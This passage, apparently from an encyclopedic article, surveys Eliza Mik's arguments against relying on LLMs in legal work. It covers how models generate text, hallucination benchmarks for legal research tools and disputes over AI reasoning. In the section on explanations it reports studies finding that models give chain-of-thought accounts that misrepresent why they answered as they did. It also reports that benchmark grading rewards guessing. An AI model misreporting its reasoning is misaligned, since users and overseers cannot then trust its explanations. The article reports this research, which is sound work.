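# Eliza Mik on large language models in legal practice and their limits

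## Eliza Mik, her writings on AI in law, and how language models produce text

Eliza Mik is a law scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who argues that lawyers should not rely on text generated by large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people then use it to generate text. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Since 2024 Mik has made this argument in three papers and at least two seminars. She is a contract lawyer who spent years in the software business, and many of her examples concern drafting and performing contracts.

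### Career and writings

Mik joined the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in January 2021, according to her profile there, after nine years at Singapore Management University and one at Melbourne Law School. Before entering academia, she worked in-house for software and telecommunications companies in Australia, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, advising on matters such as software licensing and technology procurement. Her doctorate dealt with the private law of e-commerce and with automated transactions. From 2014 she worked on smart contracts, which are programs, usually on a blockchain, that carry out the terms of a deal automatically.

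Her main statement on generative AI is *Caveat Lector* (2024), Latin for "reader beware", a long article she released as a working draft in March 2024, ahead of publication in the Rutgers Business Law Review. A shorter paper, *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations*, followed that July and is about the difficulty of calling an answer false when the law is unsettled. She presented it in Vienna at a workshop on generative AI and law, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the university's notice of the workshop (2024). The third paper, *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026), came out early that year and is about whether LLMs can draft contracts. The same university research grant, for testing the limits of machine learning in legal tasks, supported both it and *Caveat Lector*.

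The only public record of each of the two seminars is a short announcement. Mik gave "In Contempt of Reality" at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University in April 2025. According to the university's notice (2025), it was about how to measure the reliability of AI tools in fields that often lack an indisputable right answer. "Revisiting Legal Hallucinations" was an online seminar in March 2026, and the university's announcement (2026) includes a fairly full abstract. The abstract is a useful statement of her current position, but it leaves out the arguments for her conclusions.

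### The thesis and its limits

Mik argues that LLMs learn how words follow one another but not whether a sentence is true, so they misstate the law as fluently as they state it correctly. She says readers mistake this fluency for expertise, especially when they know too little law to catch the errors. She concludes that anyone who intends to rely on the output should verify every sentence.

She opens *Caveat Lector* with IBM Watson, the system that beat two human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Commentators expected Watson to transform the legal profession, but Mik thinks it failed completely. In her view, those making predictions about LLMs are repeating the error by equating legal work with producing text. Lawyers produce text as a means of advising a client or allocating a risk.

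Mik is not quite clear about how long her warning is meant to last. In the abstract of *Caveat Lector* she tells lawyers to beware "for the time being", and in the introduction "for the foreseeable future". She also holds that bigger models will get better at predicting words without ever acquiring understanding or the ability to reason. Better models can make a warning about error rates obsolete, but her claim about what the models are would still apply after any improvement short of a new design. The models she named in 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date.

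Mik had not softened her position by the March 2026 announcement, which describes hallucinations as "here to stay". *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of legal benchmarks, offers some support for this. It reports that LLMs have improved greatly since 2024, but that hallucinations still appeared in court filings by prominent law firms in April 2026. Such filings show that the errors persist and that lawyers miss them, but not how often current models make them.

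Mik accepts that natural language processing has made unprecedented progress. She considers machine learning established in legal practice for text analytics, legal research, the prediction of judgments, and predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' sample decisions which documents in a lawsuit are relevant. In an interview with Law360, a legal news service, she encouraged lawyers to experiment. She said an LLM connected to a reliable knowledge base could improve legal question answering and information retrieval, provided the tasks were "basic" and a person reviewed every output.

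The research tools Mik accepts have since become hard to separate from the LLMs she warns against. LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023) already named Westlaw, one of the main legal research services, among the vendors building LLMs into their products. A lawyer who follows Mik's advice in 2026 therefore has to ask which part of a research tool found a case and which part wrote the text about it.

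### Contracts as a test of the thesis

In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik applies the argument to her own field by asking whether an LLM can generate a "viable" contract, meaning a document that suits the parties' transaction and complies with the governing law. She concludes that an LLM can generate a viable generic contract of sale, which the parties may sign and a court may well enforce. But she concludes that it can't generate a viable contract fitted to a particular deal, because models tend to produce common phrasing and the right clause may be uncommon; for example, delivery terms that suit a hundred tonnes of coconuts do not suit an underwater cable.

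Much of the paper covers the legal consequences. English contract law, on which Mik mostly draws, generally holds parties to the document they signed, whether or not they read it, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced the words. Courts can strike out a void clause, correct an obvious slip or imply a missing term. But they will not write the bargain for the parties, so a document with many faults may leave them with no written contract. A document with clear language but terms that make no commercial sense can be worse for the parties, because it may bind them.

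She then compares the effort of generating a contract with that of adapting a template. A law firm's template is usually based on contracts that senior lawyers have reviewed, so a reviewer can concentrate on the changes. A generated contract has no such history, so the reviewer has to check it line by line. Mik concedes that users with unlimited time, computing power and expertise could get viable contracts out of LLMs, but she objects that this may take more effort than ordinary drafting.

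That claim is about hours of work, which she does not measure. The closest she comes is citing, in a footnote, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. By her account, AI tools improved legal professionals' performance on several litigation tasks, but the gain did not appear to extend to contract drafting. She also says little about a mixed method in which a lawyer picks the template and the LLM adapts it. One of her main doubts about linking LLMs to a collection of templates is that the model could not tell which template fits the deal. That doubt does not apply when a lawyer makes the choice, and ordinary comparison software will mark every change the model made.

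### How an LLM produces text

An LLM generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The word "contract" is likely to be a single token, while a rarer word such as "indemnification" may be split into several. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is written P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), where wₙ is the next token and w₁ … wₙ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The process ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

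Suppose that after the words "contracts are enforceable" a model assigns "agreements" a probability of 0.7, "promises" 0.2 and "by" 0.1. Software that always takes the most likely token will write "agreements" every time. More often, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "promises" about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this random choice favours the most likely token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which raises "agreements" to about 0.91 and cuts "promises" to about 0.07.

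This random draw is one reason the same prompt, the instruction a user types in, can produce different text each time. Mik considers this a drawback of LLMs as drafting tools, because a lawyer may spend hours perfecting a prompt and still not get the same document twice.

The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts in the training text get similar embeddings. In Mik's examples, "contract" is closer to "agreement" than to "ship", and "sign" may be close to both "contract" and "street". A mechanism called attention then adjusts each token's numbers based on other tokens in the text, so the model can treat "bank" differently in a passage about rivers than in one about loans.

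Mik stresses that embeddings come from training and are unrelated to the transaction at hand. This is true of the starting values, but attention recomputes them from the prompt, so the details of a deal that a lawyer types in change what the model writes. Her point still supports two narrower claims, that details left out of the prompt cannot affect the output and that a model may give too little weight to details included in it.

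### Pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. Nobody needs to label the text, because the next token already serves as the correct answer.

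Phrases that appear often in the training text strongly affect a model's weights. If "contracts are enforceable agreements" is common in that text, Mik explains, a model asked what a contract is will probably produce those words. If "contracts require mens rea" had been common instead, the model would probably have repeated that, although mens rea (a guilty mind) belongs to criminal law and has nothing to do with forming a contract. Pre-training rewards both completions in the same way, so any preference for the true one has to come from the choice of training text or from a later stage.

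In that later stage, called fine-tuning, the model is trained further on a smaller set of examples, or on human ratings of its answers, to fit it to particular tasks. Mik sees two difficulties for law. The first is that good examples require expertise. Labelling a clause as compliant with consumer law takes legal training, whereas anyone can label a photograph of a cat. Even an expert may be unable to label an indemnity clause good or bad without knowing the deal it belongs to. The second is that ratings fit the model to the opinions of the raters, who may be wrong.

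In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik writes that a model working from left to right cannot go back and correct its text or plan ahead. Each token does stay in place once generated, but developers now also train reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can write a draft, find a mistake in it and produce a corrected version before the user sees a final answer.

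A model's weights stay fixed until developers train it again, so on its own it has no information about a case decided last week. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). As LLRX explains to lawyers, the system sends the user's question, perhaps reworded, to a database, then passes the results to the model along with the question and an instruction to keep to those documents. The model still writes its answer token by token, but it now bases each prediction partly on the retrieved passages. This reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Mik accepts that outside sources can be more current than anything stored in the weights, but she doubts that a model can tell a relevant passage from an irrelevant one or resolve a conflict between two sources.

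### What "hallucination" means

Mik, following technical research, defines a hallucination as text that seems fluent and natural but is "factually incorrect, nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input". This covers both factual errors, such as citing a judgment that no court ever gave, and misreported sources, such as stating the opposite of what a judgment supplied to the model held. RAG is aimed mainly at errors like the invented judgment and can leave the misreported holding uncorrected.

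Mik links hallucination to the way LLMs work. A model computes the next token whether or not its training text covered the subject, and it produces true and false sentences by the same steps. Law360 recounts her example of a chatbot that confidently argued that a subatomic particle could be president. The example is weak, since the user had asked for that argument. The legal counterpart is more worrying. When people without a lawyer include a mistaken idea of the law in their question, the model is likely to accept the mistake and build on it, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*.

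Mik finds the word "hallucination" misleading because in ordinary speech it suggests something obviously bizarre, while hallucinated text looks sound. An invented precedent has a plausible case name and a citation in the proper form, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone that it is invented. She objects more broadly to terms borrowed from human minds, such as "learning" and "knowledge", which she argues hide the fact that LLMs replicate patterns of words. She has still used "hallucination" in the titles of her workshop paper and both seminars.

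Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, define legal hallucinations differently, as output "that is not consistent with legal facts". Their definition does not require the text to look plausible, and it presupposes that there are legal facts to compare the output with, which Mik disputes for many legal questions. Researchers who fix a definition can produce a count that is valid for it, so the 2026 announcement goes too far in stating that the lack of an accepted definition leaves no reliable way to measure how often hallucinations occur. But researchers cannot conclude that one model is more reliable than another by comparing counts based on different definitions.

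## Why Mik holds that language models cannot understand or reason about law

In the theoretical part of *Caveat Lector*, Mik argues that because LLMs learn from text, they cannot understand language, know facts or reason, and that they hallucinate as a result. Her argument combines three claims: that LLMs have no inner understanding of words, that they cannot perform tasks that require reasoning, and that they are unreliable on law. These claims need different evidence, because a system without understanding might still produce sound legal arguments, and one that reasons well might still misreport a case. Mik partly accepts this. She writes that a practising lawyer has little reason to care whether an LLM understands text as long as its output is good, but she also treats the lack of understanding as a reason to expect bad output.

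### Meaning and symbol grounding

Mik starts from the work of two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as text, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to recover i. Text contains only the expressions, so a model trained only on text has too little information to learn the pairs.

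They illustrate this by imagining a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can take one person's place in small talk. But when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with stock praise, because it has never linked "rope" or "coconut" to any object.

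Mik argues that language models lack symbol grounding, the connection between a word and the thing or concept outside the text that it stands for. "Apple" refers to a fruit, but "indemnity", a promise to cover someone else's loss, has no such object. Mik accepts that its meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, such as liability, obligation, risk and loss, but she argues that these concepts must eventually connect to the physical world. To understand "loss", one has to understand that events damage objects and injure people, and that legal systems hold people accountable for what they do. In her view, an LLM could process thousands of indemnity clauses without ever making that connection.

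She cites Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) for the point about relations, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes mainly from the role a concept plays among other concepts. A treaty stays valid if someone destroys the paper, so "treaty" cannot simply mean the paper. People would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that exists only online, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text records how people connect such concepts, and a model that learns to predict text may recover many of the connections. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that the model's concepts fully match human ones, and they think experience of the world may give a machine the richest understanding. Mik argues almost entirely from the training data and the training objective, but Piantadosi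 and Hill hold that nobody can tell what a model understands from these or from its design, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from their community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy. People can talk about it without any contact with it because others have used the name before them. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen suggest that LLMs may inherit reference in the same way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) connects their argument to semantic externalism, the dominant view of meaning in the philosophy of language since the 1980s. Law has many similar cases, such as a lawyer drafting a contract for an underwater cable without having seen one. But the lawyer has seen other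 cables and other seas, so the parallel with an LLM is not exact.

Mik writes of a "broader academic consensus" that LLMs can neither understand nor reason, but there was no consensus on understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It takes this finding from an article by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that Mik also cites.

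Her premise about text is also dated. Developers now train leading models on images too, and often on sound and video. Mik considered this approach in 2024 and thought it extremely difficult in practice, asking how many images or virtual worlds a model would need to learn "possession" or "transfer". Her question is fair, because a photograph can show who is holding a thing but not who owns it. But this also weakens her own argument, because if pictures add so little to the concept of ownership, lawyers probably don't come to understand it mainly through contact with physical objects.

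Computer code is an easier case than law. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on Java programs that it cannot run, with no sample inputs or outputs. They define a program's meaning as the link between its inputs and outputs. Developers now supply that link by letting models run code and training them on the results. Lawyers cannot test an indemnity clause this way. They have to wait for a dispute, and most clauses never reach a court.

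### Parametric knowledge

Mik uses the term "parametric knowledge" for the information a model stores in its weights during training, though she would prefer "parametric memory". Her main objection is that what a model stores depends on how often a string of words occurs, not on whether it is true. Her example is "contracts require mens rea", a false statement that a model could store if it occurred often enough. She adds that this knowledge has gaps because people rarely write down the obvious, such as that a vase thrown out of a window will break.

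The point about gaps has not held up well, because current models easily answer questions about falling vases. The mens rea example is hypothetical, but people do hold mistaken beliefs about law, such as that a contract always has to be in writing. Fine-tuning, the training after the first stage, helps with such errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, reports that it reduces some copied falsehoods, including common misconceptions. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether a statement is accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Mik's remark that in the "world" of LLMs there is no right or wrong answer.

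Frequency should worry lawyers more when facts follow no pattern, because a model cannot work out such facts from others. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. It will seldom be wrong about Einstein's, which appears many times. Case citations are similar, because nothing about a dispute over a lease reveals the volume and page where the judgment appears. On this account, a model could explain the law of leases correctly and still invent the citation that supports it.

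### Deduction, induction, abduction and analogy

Mik writes that reasoning tasks remain out of reach for deep-learning models no matter how much data they receive. She defends this claim by going through the main forms of inference.

Deduction applies a general rule to particular facts. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Lawyers need sound arguments, but Mik worries that an LLM given the rule "If it rains, then pigs fly" and the fact that it is raining may deduce that pigs are flying, because it cannot tell that the rule is false.

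But a model that did this would have reasoned correctly from a bad premise. Lawyers also get their premises from outside logic, from statutes, judgments and the client's documents, and they can give all of these to a model. Mik doubts that any training text records that pigs do not fly, but "when pigs fly" is a stock English phrase for something that will never happen. False premises are dangerous in practice mainly when they come from users who know little law.

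Induction means drawing general rules from examples. Mik grants that LLMs excel at one form of it, predicting words from billions of examples, but says they often memorise patterns instead of learning the broader rule. She also argues that induction finds correlations rather than causes, and that LLMs cannot apply what they have learned to a new situation.

Abduction means choosing the best explanation for a set of observations. A judge with several precedents may propose a rule that would explain them all and then test it. Reasoning by analogy requires picking out the similarities that matter. A rule about water escaping from a reservoir may extend to a chemical tank, because both hold something likely to do harm if it gets out, while the shape of the container is irrelevant. Mik raises the same objection to LLMs in both cases, that choosing the right rule or similarity takes knowledge of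 the world. These examples add little independent support because they depend on her earlier claim that LLMs have no such knowledge.

### AI proofs as evidence about reasoning

Mathematics now provides a direct test of whether AI systems can reason. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture that had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of n bits and return a number between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial has degree d and its output varies by a fixed amount across inputs, at least one bit must have an influence of at least 1/poly(d), so the output cannot depend only slightly on every bit.

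Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown that their conjecture, if true, would rule out a class of dramatic quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. PSI published the proof with a complete version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

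No training text contained this proof, so Mik's claim that LLMs can only replicate what has been done before is false. She could answer, correctly, that the Lean checker and not the language model guarantees that the proof is correct, but the checker only accepts or rejects an argument that something else has to find. This is not the only such case. Mik quotes the description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. Aaronson (2026) uses the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a response to the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement that Anthropic models had proved a general form of the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

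Mik uses LLMs' lack of understanding to predict what they will be unable to do, and the proofs show that her prediction about reasoning was wrong. They don't show that the models have inner understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding requires contact with the world can still say that the system proved the theorem without understanding it.

They are much weaker evidence of reliability in law. Mathematicians work from fixed axioms and can have a machine check the result, whereas lawyers argue about both the premises and the facts. Even in mathematics, a capable model can make errors. The Quantum Insider's *GPT-5 Serves as Research Assistant* (2025) recounts how Aaronson asked GPT-5 for help with a problem in quantum computing. Its first attempts were wrong, but after he pushed back several times, it suggested the key expression for the proof. Aaronson had the expertise to reject the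 bad attempts, which a person asking a chatbot about an eviction may not have.

### Hallucination, word prediction and model size

Mik also attributes hallucinations to training, because developers train LLMs to continue text, not to admit doubt or refuse to answer. Legal language adds to the problem, because its vocabulary and sentence structure differ from ordinary text and models tend to perform worse on text unlike their training data. She doesn't expect larger models to help, since they will still be "word calculators". She cites research in which larger models were often less truthful than smaller ones, and in which increasing a model's size did little to improve its knowledge of rarely mentioned subjects. She fears that errors in larger models may be harder to spot but no less common.

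The Chinese University of Hong Kong's announcement of her March 2026 seminar makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI "finally admitted" in late 2025 that hallucinations were an inevitable side-effect of text generation. This misstates OpenAI's position. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and responds that they are not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". A university library guide, IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, makes the same mistake, treating hallucinations as inevitable and citing the paper alongside a press article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable".

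The paper does support Mik on pre-training. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

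Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the validity test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of the statements the model accepts. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and pre-training tends to keep δ small too. A model that was not trained on the dates can only guess on the validity test, so it fails about half the time. Doubling that error rate gives one, so nearly every birthday it states will be wrong.

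The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. Mik suggests that training text in which correct statements of the law are common would be a good first step, but the proof implies that this could not be enough on its own. The proof also weakens her explanation, because it does not depend on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of text, and they describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though its use would be limited.

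Later training could teach models to decline to answer when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 0.9, the model loses nine points for an error, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that current post-training makes the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

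OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost the same share correct (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). Abstaining therefore removed most of the errors, but more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong. Abstaining would also be harder in legal work, because a memorandum contains dozens of statements and the model would have to judge its confidence in each of them.

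Mik's advice to verify everything holds as long as hallucinations persist, even if they are not inevitable. OpenAI accepts that they persist and calls them a fundamental challenge for all LLMs. It says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could determine.

OpenAI also agrees with Mik that making models larger is not the cure for these errors. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply respond that it can't answer a question in the language, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is. But other changes in training can remove errors that Mik would attribute to word prediction. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, also generates text one token at a time,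 but it spells the word out letter by letter and reliably counts one.

### Explanations as generated text

A lawyer who doubts an LLM's answer can ask for its reasons, but Mik objects that the model produces its explanation in the same way as the answer, so the explanation needs checking too. She considers explanations essential in law, where a question may have several acceptable answers and the reasoning behind an answer can matter more than the answer. A surprising legal argument sometimes turns out to be right once the reader has followed the reasoning.

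Mik cites two studies from 2023. Muru Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer and then a wrong explanation to support it, even though they could recognise the explanation as wrong when shown it alone. Mik attributes this to the models' tendency to stay consistent with text they have already generated. Miles Turpin and colleagues studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They found that the written reasoning often misrepresented why the model gave its answer. Both studies predate today's reasoning models, so they do not show how often those models misreport their reasoning.

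A misleading account of how a model reached its answer is not always a problem, because an argument can be good whatever caused someone to write it. Appeal courts review the reasons a judge gave, not the thoughts that led to them, and a Lean proof is correct however the system found it. A lawyer can read the cases a model cites and judge whether they support the conclusion. But the lawyer cannot safely use the explanation to learn what influenced the model. If the model took its answer from an overruled case and then justified it with a better one, the lawyer could not tell from the written reasons. The lawyer would have to research the point independently, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

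## Tests of legal accuracy and the problem of deciding which answers are correct

Researchers test a model's accuracy by comparing its output with correct answers, which they call the ground truth. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik argues that only some legal questions have a ground truth, so tests can cover only part of what lawyers ask.

### Factual and open-ended questions

Some legal questions have a single answer that anyone can look up. Mik's examples are whether a case exists, when the court decided it and what the majority ruled. A model that contradicts the sources on such a question has hallucinated. What the majority ruled is a somewhat weaker example, since lawyers often argue about exactly what a case decided.

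Other questions are about how the law applies to a problem. The relevant rules may be spread across several conflicting statutes and judgments, and two eminent judges can reach opposite conclusions from the same law. For these questions, Mik would replace "correct" with "legally feasible", meaning within the range of approaches the law allows. An unusual answer can be feasible, but one that contradicts established doctrine, such as "Contracts require mens rea", is not.

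Mik concludes that, apart from blatant errors, whether an open-ended answer contains a hallucination is a matter of opinion. The number found therefore depends on who checks the answer. A judge will notice more doubtful statements than a law student, and a reader with no legal training may notice none. Detection software does not help, because it also needs a ground truth. In the abstract of *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations*, she goes further and promises to establish the "practical impossibility" of measuring such hallucinations reliably.

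Part of this conclusion follows from the definition alone. If a hallucination is a departure from a ground truth, nobody can count hallucinations where no ground truth exists. People can still assess the answers, as law schools do when they mark essays. Mik accepts in *Caveat Lector* that such assessment is possible, though she expects it to be extremely difficult and to require expertise.

### A contract question with two defensible answers

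Suppose a seller emails an offer of 500 office chairs at a stated price, and the buyer replies, "Agreed. Our lawyers will draw up the contract." Before anyone signs, the market price rises and the seller pulls out. One lawyer argues that there was already a contract, because the parties had agreed on the goods and the price and the document would only have recorded the deal. Another argues that there was no contract, because the reply shows that the parties did not mean to be bound until they signed. Common-law courts have accepted both arguments, depending on the wording and on how the parties behaved.

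Suppose a test includes this question and the answer key lists "no contract" as correct. A model that answers "yes" and gives good reasons would be marked as hallucinating. If someone with the other view had written the key, the same answer would have been marked correct. Under the original key, a model would also get credit for answering "no" for a bad reason, such as that every contract has to be in writing.

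A grader using Mik's standard would accept both answers but reject one that said the seller could withdraw because the seller lacked mens rea. The grader could also be stricter than Mik suggests and reject an answer on either side if it presents the law on this point as clear, because the law is unclear.

The same gap affects training, because fine-tuning a model on the chairs question requires someone to label an answer as good. The people who write the labelling instructions will tend to choose one view, and the model learns their choice as if it were the law. Human ratings have the same problem, and Mik adds that the raters are usually crowd workers. Developers often pay them per item, which gives them a reason to skip the instructions.

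Careful labelling is possible but expensive. Mik describes CUAD, a dataset for contract review. The law students who labelled it attended 70 to 100 hours of training and followed more than 100 pages of guidelines. Three other annotators checked each label, and the dataset is worth over $2 million by a conservative estimate. But it is easier to agree on what kind of clause a passage contains than on whether the seller sold the chairs. Developers could avoid choosing between two answers by training the model on both, with the reasons for each.

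### Testing what models remember about cases

Mik takes her figures mainly from the study by Dahl and colleagues. She cites the January 2024 version, in which hallucination rates ran from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. In the version published that June, Dahl and colleagues give a range of 58%, for ChatGPT 4, to 88%. The early version covered only three models, according to *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

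Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and devised fourteen tasks. The easy ones included saying whether a case exists and which court decided it. Harder ones asked for a quotation from the judgment or the year a court overruled it. The hardest included stating the central holding and saying whether two cases agree. They ran more than 800,000 queries on four models, which had to answer from their training alone. The models made more errors on harder tasks, and on whether two Supreme Court cases agree, they did about as well as guessing.

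The researchers took the correct answers for nine of the tasks from existing databases. For the other five, they asked each model the same question twice, with random sampling switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. But a model can repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

The method needs no answer key, but it does not fully solve Mik's problem. It works for the facts or the holding of a case because the judgment limits which answers can be true. It would not work for the office chairs, where a model that answered "yes" once and "no" once would have given two defensible answers.

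The percentages describe models that are now obsolete, and few lawyers need to recall a randomly chosen federal case from memory.

### Testing commercial research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products that lawyers buy and that use RAG, which the providers had advertised as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers prepared 202 open-ended queries and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. For comparison, the researchers put the same queries to GPT-4 without a database.

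| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 131 | 37 | 34 (17%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 40 | 128 | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 85 | 51 | 66 (33%) |
| GPT-4 | March–April | 98 | 17 | 87 (43%) |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low error rate largely because it seldom gave a full answer. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate was 46%, close to those of GPT-4 (47%) and Westlaw (44%). Only Lexis+ AI did clearly better, at 21%. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error count. They also counted a whole answer as incorrect if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw at a disadvantage because it wrote the longest answers.

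Magesh and colleagues first checked whether each answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that the sources it cited supported it. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support for this is "misgrounded". A correct answer that cites nothing is "ungrounded", which they counted as incomplete. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists will miss a misgrounded answer, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the preprint, suggests that such answers may be worse than invented cases.

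This grading answers part of Mik's claim that measurement is impossible. It is often clear whether a case supports a statement, even when the answer to the legal question is not. In the chairs example, graders could not mark "yes" right or wrong, but they could check whether the cited cases exist, match the model's descriptions of them and are still good law. Graders can also be fairly consistent. When a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written criteria, the final labels matched 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77.

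Most of the questions had a known answer. The bar exam questions came with the publisher's answer key. Where federal appeals courts disagree about a rule, the researchers asked for the law in one named circuit, so that the question had a settled answer. They cite Mik's point that legal queries often have no single clear-cut answer. The study therefore extends reliable measurement well beyond names and dates, but not to questions whose answers competent lawyers dispute.

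### Why retrieval leaves errors

Mik doubted RAG partly because the Westlaw and LexisNexis databases hold legal sources, not ready-made answers. Magesh and colleagues saw the tools fail both at finding the right source and at using it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. It also presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material and then misread it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, and in several answers it stated the opposite of what the court had held.

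The same test counts against Mik's claim that LLMs are "technically incapable of correcting the user's prompt". GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of the 22 queries with a false premise. One of the 22 asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. GPT-4 did not hallucinate on that query or on the nine other absurd ones.

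In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval tools still made many errors. They tested the tools against a list of every US state's unemployment insurance requirements, which government lawyers had spent months compiling. On yes-or-no questions, Westlaw's AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while a standard RAG system had scored 70%. Guessing would score 50% if the two answers were equally common. Afane and colleagues call the lawyers' list an "ostensible ground truth", which is sensible because even specialists can miss a provision.

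In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general RAG application, which could search only a small set of briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers. These included missed legal nuance as well as false statements, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. It may be closer to Mik's concern, which is whether a competent lawyer would accept the answer.

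### Benchmarks and the bar exam

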